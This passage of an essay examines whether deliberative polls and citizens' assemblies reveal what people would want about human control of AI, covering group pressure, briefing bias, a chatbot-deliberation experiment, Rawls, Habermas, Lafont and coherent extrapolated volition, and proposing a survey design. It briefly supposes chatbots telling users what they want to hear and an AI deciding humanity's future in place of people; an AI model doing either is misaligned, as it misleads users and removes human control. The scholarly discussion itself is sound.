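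Random mixing helps less when nearly everyone in a country already agrees, as may be true of human control of AI. Roughly 80% of people backed human control in the AP-NORC survey. If 80% of a population holds an opinion, about 97% of randomly chosen groups of ten will have a majority for it, so almost every group will be fairly like-minded. A balanced briefing can supply the missing arguments, but people may take them less seriously if nobody in the room believes them.

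Some results on AI look like what Sunstein would predict. Most participants in the poll on AI glasses already wanted the wearer to direct each capture, and even more of them did after discussion. But the average Norwegian participant began slightly against AI in parole decisions and ended slightly in favour, rather than moving further against it. Tanzanians' strong wish to spend the gas money didn't grow stronger. Discussion evidently doesn't always make a large majority larger, though when it does, the increase is weaker evidence of reflection than a change against the majority would be.

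The reassuring findings also come mostly from polls where participants answered confidential questionnaires and gave no joint verdict. Citizens' assemblies and juries write joint recommendations, and *Deliberative Distortions* acknowledges that a collective decision may change the effects of discussion. For example, group pressure could have influenced the near-unanimous votes in Belgium more than it influenced the Norwegian results.

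### Whether deliberation favours one side

Even a fair discussion among very different people might push their values in a particular direction. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger looked for this pattern in deliberative polls in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010). They found that participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values, meaning more concern for people elsewhere, more support for equality, and more readiness to act together through shared institutions.

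A large online poll on climate and energy in 2021 fits the pattern. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 962 Americans deliberated and 661 served as a control group. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, support among Republicans rose from about 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants.

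A shift in one direction isn't proof of bias, because if people start out underestimating a problem, good information will move most of them the same way. Participants who had been most opposed to climate policies increased their agreement with four factual statements about climate change the most, and people whose beliefs changed also tended to change their views on policy. Learning would produce this pattern, but so would a slanted briefing. Hewitt and two colleagues, whose experiment with chatbots comes later in this section, point out that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing, and that nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint.

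The pattern also has exceptions. Deliberation turned Tanzanians against giving every household a share of the gas money, which would have been a very egalitarian policy. Their opinions on cash payments moved closer to those of the country's policy elite, so they may have deferred to the experts on the panels. But they didn't defer on everything, because they still wanted to spend the money when the traditional expert advice was to save most of it.

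It is harder to tell learning from bias on AI than on climate change, because experts disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. If deliberation does favour collective action, it would tend to raise support for public authority over AI (level three), and especially for international agreements, whatever their merits. It might also make people more willing to let public services use AI for everyone's benefit, which could explain part of the Norwegian shift. It would have much less effect on opinions about whether an agent should ask before spending someone's money. This possible bias is therefore a stronger reason for caution about the juries' requests for regulators and global rules than about the demand to approve an agent's actions.

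The few before-and-after figures on regulating AI show little sign of such a tilt. In Taiwan, support for fining platforms and for making them responsible fell slightly during the event. Organisers could test for a tilt directly by adding a few questions about general values to both questionnaires and checking whether opinions on AI changed along with the answers.

### What remains a year later

In Tanzania, interviewers phoned people weeks after the event and still found the differences. These results count against the explanation that participants changed their answers only to fit in, since such changes should disappear soon after participants go home.

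Stanford's America in One Room polls provide evidence over a longer period. In the first, in 2019, more than 500 registered voters met to discuss national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyses its effects on partisan divisions. A later article, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, reports that about a year after the poll, participants differed significantly from a control group in their voting intentions and actual voting behaviour, which it attributes to greater political engagement.

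The climate poll was part of the same series, and Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues returned to its participants in October 2022, just before the midterm elections. Among people who had deliberated, those who said climate mattered more to their vote were much more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference to which party people preferred. For crime, which the poll hadn't covered, the relationship was similar in both groups. Deliberation also seems to have made climate more important to people's votes by increasing their worry, their knowledge and their belief that the problem was serious.

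The change that lasted was therefore in how much climate counted when people thought about voting. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues don't report whether participants still held the policy opinions they had reached a year earlier. A Republican who came round to wind power in September 2021 might have gone off it by the following summer. (Participants who didn't consider climate important were actually less likely than similar people in the control group to want Democrats in charge. Their rating came after the deliberation, though, so this wasn't a comparison of randomly chosen groups.)

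A lasting change in how important people consider AI could matter more than a change in their opinions about it. In Jain's poll, even voters who expected AI to cause human extinction rarely treated it as a top issue. Many people already say they want humans in control, and deliberation might lead them to vote accordingly. A follow-up to one of the polls on AI could test this and show whether participants still held the opinions they had at the end of the poll.

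### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether talking to an AI changes people's opinions in the same way as talking to each other. They took 65 proposals from four earlier American deliberative polls, including 36 from the 2023 poll on chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford. The rest concerned voting, taxes, benefits, and climate and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans, asked for their opinions on one group of proposals, and had each person talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel so that the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from that of simply using a chatbot. Afterwards everyone gave their opinions again.

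The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. In both sets, proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support here too, and chance is unlikely to explain either result. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel.

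This is useful evidence about deliberative polls as well as chatbots. Someone typing alone at a computer feels no group pressure, so if ten minutes with a chatbot moves average opinion in roughly the same direction as a weekend with other people, the arguments probably explain a good part of the shifts in the polls. But the match could also arise because chatbots and the people who write briefings rely on the same mainstream sources. Both would then push opinion the same way even if those sources were slanted.

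The results differed on polarization. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is no real change. Opinions overall also spread out slightly, whereas in the polls they had drawn closer together. However, the increase in spread wasn't clearly larger than among the people who had talked about travel.

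Discussion and a chatbot can move average opinion in a similar way but affect the gap between the parties differently. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal 8 and Republicans rate it 4, with equal numbers of each. If discussion raises only the Republican rating, to 5, the overall average rises by half a point and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. If a chatbot raises both ratings by half a point, the average also rises by half a point, but the gap stays at 4.

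Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas a fellow citizen from the other party won't, but they didn't test this. Whatever the reason, talking to an AI doesn't seem to be a full substitute for deliberation. It may give a cheap early indication of which way average opinion would move, but it doesn't bring people who disagree closer together as deliberation does, so it could mislead a researcher about how much disagreement would remain after reflection.

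Chatbots are an especially awkward choice for questions about human control, because the companies that make them have a stake in the answers. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be particularly worrying if a chatbot influenced people differently from a deliberative poll in ways that benefited the model's maker. They found no clear differences between the six models, even though users liked some much more than others. This offers some reassurance about any single company. But all AI companies might prefer a public that doesn't ask for strict rules, and comparing their models can't reveal a bias they all share.

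### Whether people notice the change

About 44% of people who discussed policy with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal. Whether people notice a change matters for judging its quality. Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls partly on the grounds that participants change their minds by recognising reasons they endorse. Someone who doesn't realise their opinion has changed can hardly say what convinced them, or consider whether it should have.

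The 44% doesn't show how many changes went unnoticed, because Hewitt and colleagues don't report whether the people who said they had changed were the ones whose answers had moved. People also answer the same question slightly differently on different occasions without having reconsidered it. Some may have said yes only to be polite or to seem open-minded. Deliberative polls could collect better evidence with almost no extra effort by asking participants at the end what they had answered at the start, comparing their recollections with the records, and asking those who had moved to explain why.

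### Simulated participants

The cheapest substitute for deliberation would be to have AI agents debate on behalf of simulated people. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of such debates, but they say their simulated people aren't meant to forecast human behaviour accurately, and they didn't test whether real people with the same backgrounds would have changed their minds in the same way.

In 5,947 debates about how to divide a budget, the final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific numbers. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. These debates are a poor model of reflection because length and stubbornness had more influence than logic, and they compare badly with the human polls in which neither majorities nor facilitators dominated.

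The 746 real people in the study also revised their own budgets. The average change was 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and suggests that arguing a case in person adds a little to the effect of being interviewed and seeing the result. The two averages themselves are harder to interpret, because nobody filled in the budget twice without taking part in some process in between. People who divide 100 points between four priorities will probably not repeat their exact numbers, even if they haven't changed their minds.

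## Whether a deliberating sample can stand in for idealized reflection

Suppose a deliberative poll on AI had a perfect random sample, a fair briefing and no group pressure, and 80% of participants ended up wanting people to stay in control. We would know what a few hundred people thought on a Sunday afternoon. To treat the 80% as evidence of what humanity would want after ideal reflection takes an argument with several steps. If X is whatever the participants favoured, it goes like this:

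1. After deliberating, most members of this sample favoured X.
2. Most of the public would favour X if they went through the same event.
3. Most of the public would favour X if they were well informed and had heard the main arguments.
4. People would endorse X under ideal reflection.

### Testing the steps

Statement 2 follows from statement 1 if the sample is large and resembles the public. The main danger is that people who accept an invitation may respond to deliberation differently from people who decline. In Norway, participants were much more likely to have a degree. Researchers can partly check for this problem by comparing graduates with non-graduates in the sample. If opinions in both groups moved by about the same amount, the surplus of graduates probably did little to distort the result.

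Getting from "would favour X after this event" to "would favour X if well informed" is harder, because there are many ways to be well informed. Another fair-minded team might invite different experts or open with a different example. Organisers could run the same poll twice, with briefings from two separate teams. If the results matched, statement 3 would be much better supported. No organiser of a poll on AI seems to have tried this.

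The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes giving mini-publics the power to make decisions, so her acceptance of statement 3 carries some weight. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that organisers can solve the sampling problems of deliberative polls, and writes that the polls then reflect what most citizens would think if they were informed and had the chance to form a considered opinion. She insists that this is the considered opinion of the majority, not of "the people". A deliberative poll therefore doesn't justify statement 4, which drops the word "most".

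Statement 4 also requires that no further information, time or personal growth would reverse the majority, and most of the doubt is about this requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90% confident of statement 2 given statement 1, 80% confident of statement 3 given statement 2, and 50% confident of statement 4 given statement 3. The probability of statement 4 is then at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%, and could be higher because statement 4 might be true even if an earlier statement is false. Organisers put a great deal of effort into sampling, but a perfect sample would raise the 36% only to 40%, since better sampling can't do much to reduce the doubt about the last step.

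### What ideal reflection would require

The political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "considered judgment" differently from pollsters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he meant a judgment that someone makes while reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and with nothing to gain or lose. He was willing to discard judgments made with hesitation. A good deliberative poll provides most of these conditions, but an average answer near the middle of the scale hardly suggests conviction.

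For Rawls, however, considered judgments are where reflection starts. A person then looks for general principles that would explain those judgments, compares these principles with rival ones and the arguments for each, and revises judgments or principles until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In its full version, people consider every principle that might plausibly fit their judgments, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

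A mini-public can leave much of this process undone, as the Belgian panel did. After three weekends, its members wanted a doctor to make the final decision in medicine but could accept a decision by a machine in war, and the panel's text doesn't reconcile the two judgments. A principle about emotion or accountability might justify the difference. If members couldn't find such a principle that they still believed after testing it on other cases, they would have to change their minds about medicine or war.

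Some philosophers give the public a smaller part in the process. In a study of social disadvantage, Wolff and de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory in response. Baderin would use the public's judgments about particular cases and leave the theories to philosophers, partly because philosophers' principles may already shape their judgments. Mini-publics on AI could be a good source of judgments about particular cases, since their members have judged cases such as kidney matching, parole and payments by AI agents.

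The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, lists four features of proper argumentation: it excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal chance to speak, participants mean what they say, and neither external nor internal coercion affects their answers. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in such a discussion.

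Meeting this standard takes much more than a majority in a representative sample. A rule on parole software would have to be acceptable to prisoners and victims of crime, and a sample of 118 Norwegians may not have included any prisoners. Many of the people affected by decisions about humanity's long-run future haven't been born. Habermas also wants real people to do the arguing, because individuals are bad at imagining how a rule looks from someone else's position, so a sample can't fully stand in for the people outside it.

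Habermas doesn't expect everyone to agree on everything, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he separates moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interests, from ethical ones, about what a good life is for a person or a community. Whether a prisoner should be able to appeal against a machine's ruling is a moral question. Whether it is better for people to steer their own future than to live equally comfortable lives under an AI's direction looks more like an ethical one, so even perfect discussion might leave different cultures with different answers to it. Critics doubt that the two kinds of question can be separated so clearly, and human control may be a case where they can't be.

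Fishkin's standard is much lower. In a passage Lafont quotes, he says deliberative polling "has a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people". The good conditions he has in mind are ones an organiser can provide. He claims only statement 3, so anyone who uses a deliberative poll to predict ideal reflection needs other arguments for statement 4.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the most demanding standard. He proposed it as a goal for a future superintelligent AI, which would predict what people would want if they were wiser, better informed and "had grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agreed. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, these idealized people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and understand themselves perfectly.

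Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement in this sense is not a majority vote. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Pollsters could look for signs of muddle by asking follow-up questions. For example, they could ask them of the Americans in the 2023 poll who wanted chatbots to give both standardised and personalised answers.

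Yudkowsky also provisionally suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If he is right, fairly weak evidence that people would regret losing control might be enough reason not to give it up yet. Giving it up for good would require far stronger evidence that they would not regret it.

The table compares these standards with what actual events provide.

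| Condition | Under ideal reflection | Weekend deliberative poll | Multi-session assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Every relevant fact and argument | A balanced briefing and a few expert panels | More experts, and members can often ask for others |
| Time | As much as anyone needs | About 1.6 days | About 19 days over most of a year |
| Equality | Everyone concerned has an equal say | Moderators share out speaking time among those who came | The same, but articulate members can shape the final text |
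| Absence of pressure | Only reasons change people's minds | Confidential answers and no joint verdict | Joint recommendations, so more pressure to agree |
| Growth of character | People become more as they wish to be | Almost none | Perhaps some practice in listening and compromise |
| Agreement across groups | Different people's reflections converge | Many small groups, but usually one briefing and one event | Usually one group, so nobody can tell |

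Longer events mostly give participants more information and more time to think. They do little to improve character, which could matter a great deal to the wish for human control. Someone may let an AI agent run their life because they are lazy, though they wish they weren't. Another person may insist on approving every payment because of anxiety they would rather not have. Both could learn a lot about AI agents in a weekend without becoming any less lazy or anxious.

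Growth might also completely change what people care about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a computer simulation would eventually die out. If reflection can take people that far from their present concerns, a mini-public may tell us very little about what they would end up caring about.

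### People who were not in the room

Lafont's main objection is that people who didn't take part in a mini-public can't assume they would have reached its conclusion. Members are like the rest of us in that they are ordinary citizens without a hidden agenda, but supporters of binding mini-publics need them to be like us in a stronger sense, so that each outsider can make that assumption. Lafont replies that a representative sample includes people with conflicting values, and an outsider can't share the values of them all. The minority heard the same experts as the majority and still disagreed, and any given outsider might have sided with the minority.

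She also argues that deliberation undermines the claim to speak for the public. Participants resemble the public at the start, but if the event works, they learn more and come to think differently. The better the deliberation, the less their final opinion matches the public's. She says that passing that opinion off as the voice of the people would be "a clear case of usurpation".

Lafont's argument is strong against letting a mini-public make binding decisions, but much weaker against using its conclusions as evidence. She says it is "equally possible" that an outsider would have disagreed. Both outcomes are possible, but they are not equally probable. If 80% of a good sample ends up wanting a human to rule on parole, a randomly chosen outsider would probably have ended up wanting it too. But an outsider who cares above all about treating similar prisoners alike, and thinks software does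 that best, has good reason to expect that they would have been among the 20%.

Lafont herself proposes using mini-publics as evidence. A minority could point to one in which most people came to share its view, and use that to reopen a debate that the majority considered closed. She doesn't want anyone to treat the result as decisive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage could bring the participants' reasons to everyone else, and that those reasons should carry some weight if the sample was representative. Researchers could test this by giving the reasons to people who weren't there and seeing how many find them convincing. If few do, either the reasons need more explanation than a newspaper can give, or something other than reasons changed the participants' minds.

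Lafont's discussion of criminal sentencing also applies to AI in parole. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that politicians would whip up demand for harsher sentences after a horrific crime, and proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee sentencing. Lafont answers that only a public that has settled its own view can resist such politicians, and cites European opposition to the death penalty. If a mini-public approved parole software, the government might introduce it without persuading the rest of the public. If someone the software released then committed a murder, the public would have no considered opinion to help it resist politicians who exploited the crime.

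Lafont's deeper question is whether the actual people should rule or the hypothetical people they would be if better informed. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes would be an extreme case of rule by hypothetical people. Someone who values human control for its own sake might object even if the extrapolation were accurate, because nobody alive would have made the decision.

Yudkowsky anticipated this and writes that the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against such an arrangement. He wanted humanity to stay in charge of its own destiny, but the AI would still determine what people wished. For everyday life he recommends much more restraint, and says nobody should act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes unless the friend would readily agree with it. A company that cited a deliberative poll to override what its users actually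 say would break that rule.

### Why a step towards the ideal may lead away from it

A mini-public held under closer to ideal conditions may not produce a result closer to that of ideal reflection, although people who use mini-publics to predict ideal reflection usually assume it will. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund 2006) bases this doubt on what economists call the problem of the second best. When a situation fails to meet one of several ideal conditions, meeting the others may no longer be an improvement. For example, not interrupting is a good rule if everyone follows it, but if everyone else interrupts, the one polite person never gets heard.

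Estlund writes about how citizens should behave in politics, and he defends disruptive protest where power has already distorted the debate. He accepts that formal meetings should resemble ideal deliberation, so he isn't attacking mini-publics. But his argument applies to them whenever someone has limited the agenda. If a Brussels juror had insisted on debating whether AI should ration electricity at all, the discussion would have been less orderly, but its result might have been closer to what an ideal discussion would produce.

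Partial information can also move opinion further from where full information would take it. Suppose people make two mistakes about parole software. They underestimate how accurate it is, which lowers support for it by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. They also underestimate how often case managers would approve its output without thinking, which raises support by 1 point. If fully informed support would be 4.5, actual support is 4.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 4.0, half a point too low. A briefing that corrects only the mistake about accuracy raises support to 5.5, which is a full point too high and twice as far from the fully informed level as before, even though participants know more.

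Briefings can still be useful, because correcting one mistake is more likely to help than to harm if organisers don't know which way the remaining mistakes push opinion. But the example shows why organisers should look for mistakes on both sides of a question, and why a large shift in opinion isn't in itself a sign of progress.

The Norwegian poll measured one step of this kind. Arnesen and colleagues found that support for using AI in parole, which began at 3.58 on the seven-point scale, rose by an estimated 0.97 points because of a day's deliberation. To predict the end point, we would need to know what further days would do. Suppose each day's effect were *r* times the previous day's. Support would eventually settle at

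3.58 + 0.97 / (1 − *r*)

If each day had half the effect of the day before (*r* = 0.5), support would settle at about 5.5, a bit above "support somewhat". If participants took back half of each day's change on the next day (*r* = −0.5), it would settle at about 4.2, barely on the favourable side of neutral. The pattern might also be less regular, and a new argument on the fifth day could send support below where it began. The Norwegian data fit all of these paths equally well, because one measured change doesn't show where support would settle.

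Different groups could also reach different conclusions. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium, depending on the course of their reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Ordinary citizens who deliberate for a weekend are unlikely to be less susceptible. So a longer discussion might not have resolved the disagreement between the Manchester and Coventry juries about hiring software.

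The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests responding to such disagreements by finding where the reasoning diverged. Two juries may have started with different values, considered different principles, or remembered different facts. An organiser can find the difference only if somebody has recorded their reasons. A jury that made a mistake can then correct it. If neither did, both conclusions may be reasonable, and the organiser should report both instead of averaging them.

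Facts about AI also go out of date quickly, and so do conclusions that depend on them. What the Norwegian participants learned about prediction models in 2022 wouldn't tell them much about AI agents. A conclusion like "doctors should decide because AI misses too many tumours" stops making sense once AI misses fewer. Conditional conclusions last longer. For example, the Australian jury wanted medical AI to perform at least as well as current practice, which is still a sensible standard after the technology improves.

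### Control and safety

The last example raises a problem that more deliberation alone wouldn't solve. Two people might give the same answer on a questionnaire, that a human should rule on parole, for different reasons. Maria fears that software would make more mistakes than a case manager. Jonas thinks that only a person should have the power to keep another person in prison.

If an expert then shows that the software makes fewer mistakes, Maria changes her mind and Jonas doesn't, so support for human decisions falls. If the next expert explains how criminals could hack the software, Maria changes back and support rises. A researcher might conclude that deliberation had weakened the wish for human control and then strengthened it, when only people's beliefs about safety had changed.

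We can put this in a formula. Let *v* be the share of people who, like Jonas, want humans to decide however safe AI is. Let *s* be the share of the others who believe that human decisions are safer. Total support for human decisions is then

*H* = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *s*

Support of 80% could mean that *v* is 20% and *s* is 75% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80), or equally that *v* is 50% and *s* is 60%. Readers of an ordinary poll that reports only the 80% can't tell whether one person in five or one in two values human direction for itself.

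A deliberative poll could do better if it also measured beliefs about safety. Suppose a briefing reduced *s* from 75% to 50%, and support for human decisions fell from 80% to 60%. Only a *v* of 20% fits both results. This assumes that people like Jonas have the same beliefs about safety as everyone else, and that the briefing didn't change anyone's values. The formula also ignores that many people have both reasons at once. Still, measuring these beliefs would take only a couple of extra questions, which the organisers of the polls on AI don't seem to have asked alongside a question about who should decide.

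### A question about who decides

A more direct approach is to remove safety from the question altogether, including the fear of an AI that turns against people, which the Collective Intelligence Project's question left in. A stricter version might read:

> Imagine an AI that makes fewer mistakes than any person or government. It understands what people care about, gives everyone's interests equal weight, and will never change in these ways. Nobody can misuse it. People's lives will go equally well whether the AI or human beings make the big decisions about humanity's future. Who should make them?
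>
> - Human beings, with advice from the AI if they want it
> - The AI, as long as human beings can take the decisions back
> - The AI, permanently
> - I don't mind

The sentence about lives going equally well removes accuracy as a reason to choose the AI. Someone who cares only about good results should then answer "I don't mind". Someone who picks human beings presumably values human direction for a reason other than good results, and the organisers should ask what it is.

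The two answers in favour of the AI need to be separate because people who can take decisions back haven't given up control altogether. Merging the answers would group them with people who want to hand over the future for good.

People with even a faint preference for human control would choose it in answer to this question, so the results can't show how much they would give up for it. Organisers could tell other randomly chosen participants that lives would be somewhat better if the AI decided, for instance because everyone would live one, five or 20 healthy years longer. If 80% chose human beings when lives were equally good, but only half did when the AI would add five years, the typical participant values human control about as much as everyone living five healthy years longer.

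Similar questions would work for smaller decisions, such as whether an AI agent that has never made an unwanted purchase, and never will, should still ask before it pays. Many people who want approval prompts today would probably say no. Their answers about parole or humanity's future are much harder to predict and could easily differ.

### A better test

The question would be more informative if asked at the end of a deliberative poll designed to test statements 3 and 4. Organisers could draw 1,200 people by lot from those willing to take part and divide them at random into three sets of 400. One set would first read a briefing by advocates of human direction, and another a briefing by advocates of letting a trustworthy AI decide. Each of these sets would meet in 40 groups of ten. The third set would be the control group.

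On a second weekend, the two deliberating sets would swap briefings, so that everyone had heard both sides by the end. If people's reflections tend to converge, the sets should move towards each other after the swap. With 400 people in each set, a gap of about seven points would be larger than chance usually produces. That threshold should be slightly higher because members of the same small group influence one another.

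That weekend could also include an exercise inspired by Rawls. Moderators would show participants pairs of their own answers that seem to conflict, such as wanting a human to decide in medicine but not in war, and ask them to explain the difference or revise an answer. Before every vote, participants would write down their main reason. Researchers who didn't know which briefing a person had read first would then sort the reasons into categories such as fear of error, accountability, human contact and self-direction. A year later, interviewers would ask everyone the same questions again.

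| Result | What it would imply |
| --- | --- |
| Both sets end with a large majority for human beings, give reasons other than safety, and hold the same view a year later | Strong evidence that an informed public would value human direction for itself, and some evidence about ideal reflection |
| Both sets would let the imagined AI decide but want humans in charge of today's AI | The demand for control is mostly a demand for safety |
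| Each set still favours whichever side it read first | The order of the arguments shapes the answer, and there is no settled opinion to extrapolate |
| The two sets agree on average, but small groups differ by more than chance explains | Much depends on who happens to be in the room |
| Opinions return to their starting point within a year | Participants hadn't made their new opinion their own, or had forgotten the reasons for it |
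| Many people say they didn't believe in the imagined AI | Their answers still mix control with safety |

Organisers would need to be careful with the small groups, because groups of ten differ a lot by chance. If 60% of all participants favoured human beings, the share in a typical group would be about 15 points above or below that even if discussion had no effect.

Many participants might well refuse, with good reason, to accept the description of the AI. Companies have an interest in describing their products as safe, and a question about a perfect AI can sound like an advertisement. Once people had handed over power, nobody could check the promise that the AI would never change. Someone who keeps thinking about what would happen if the promise were false is reasoning sensibly about the real world, but isn't answering the question.

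Others might object that the description is incoherent. If deciding their own future is part of what makes people's lives go well, their lives can't go equally well without it. An AI that gave weight to what people care about might also hand the decisions back to anyone who wanted to make them. Participants who object this way would be saying that they value human direction, so it would be a mistake to discard their answers along with those of people who just didn't trust the AI. The written reasons would help to distinguish the two groups.

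It might also help to start with a task that lets participants see for themselves how reliable the software is. They could play a simple game for small prizes, first making their own choices and then watching software make better ones. For the final round, they would choose whether to play themselves or let the software play for them. Those who played themselves, knowing that the software would probably win them more, would show that they were willing to give up likely winnings to keep control. The stakes, though, would be tiny compared with those of parole decisions, let alone the future of humanity.
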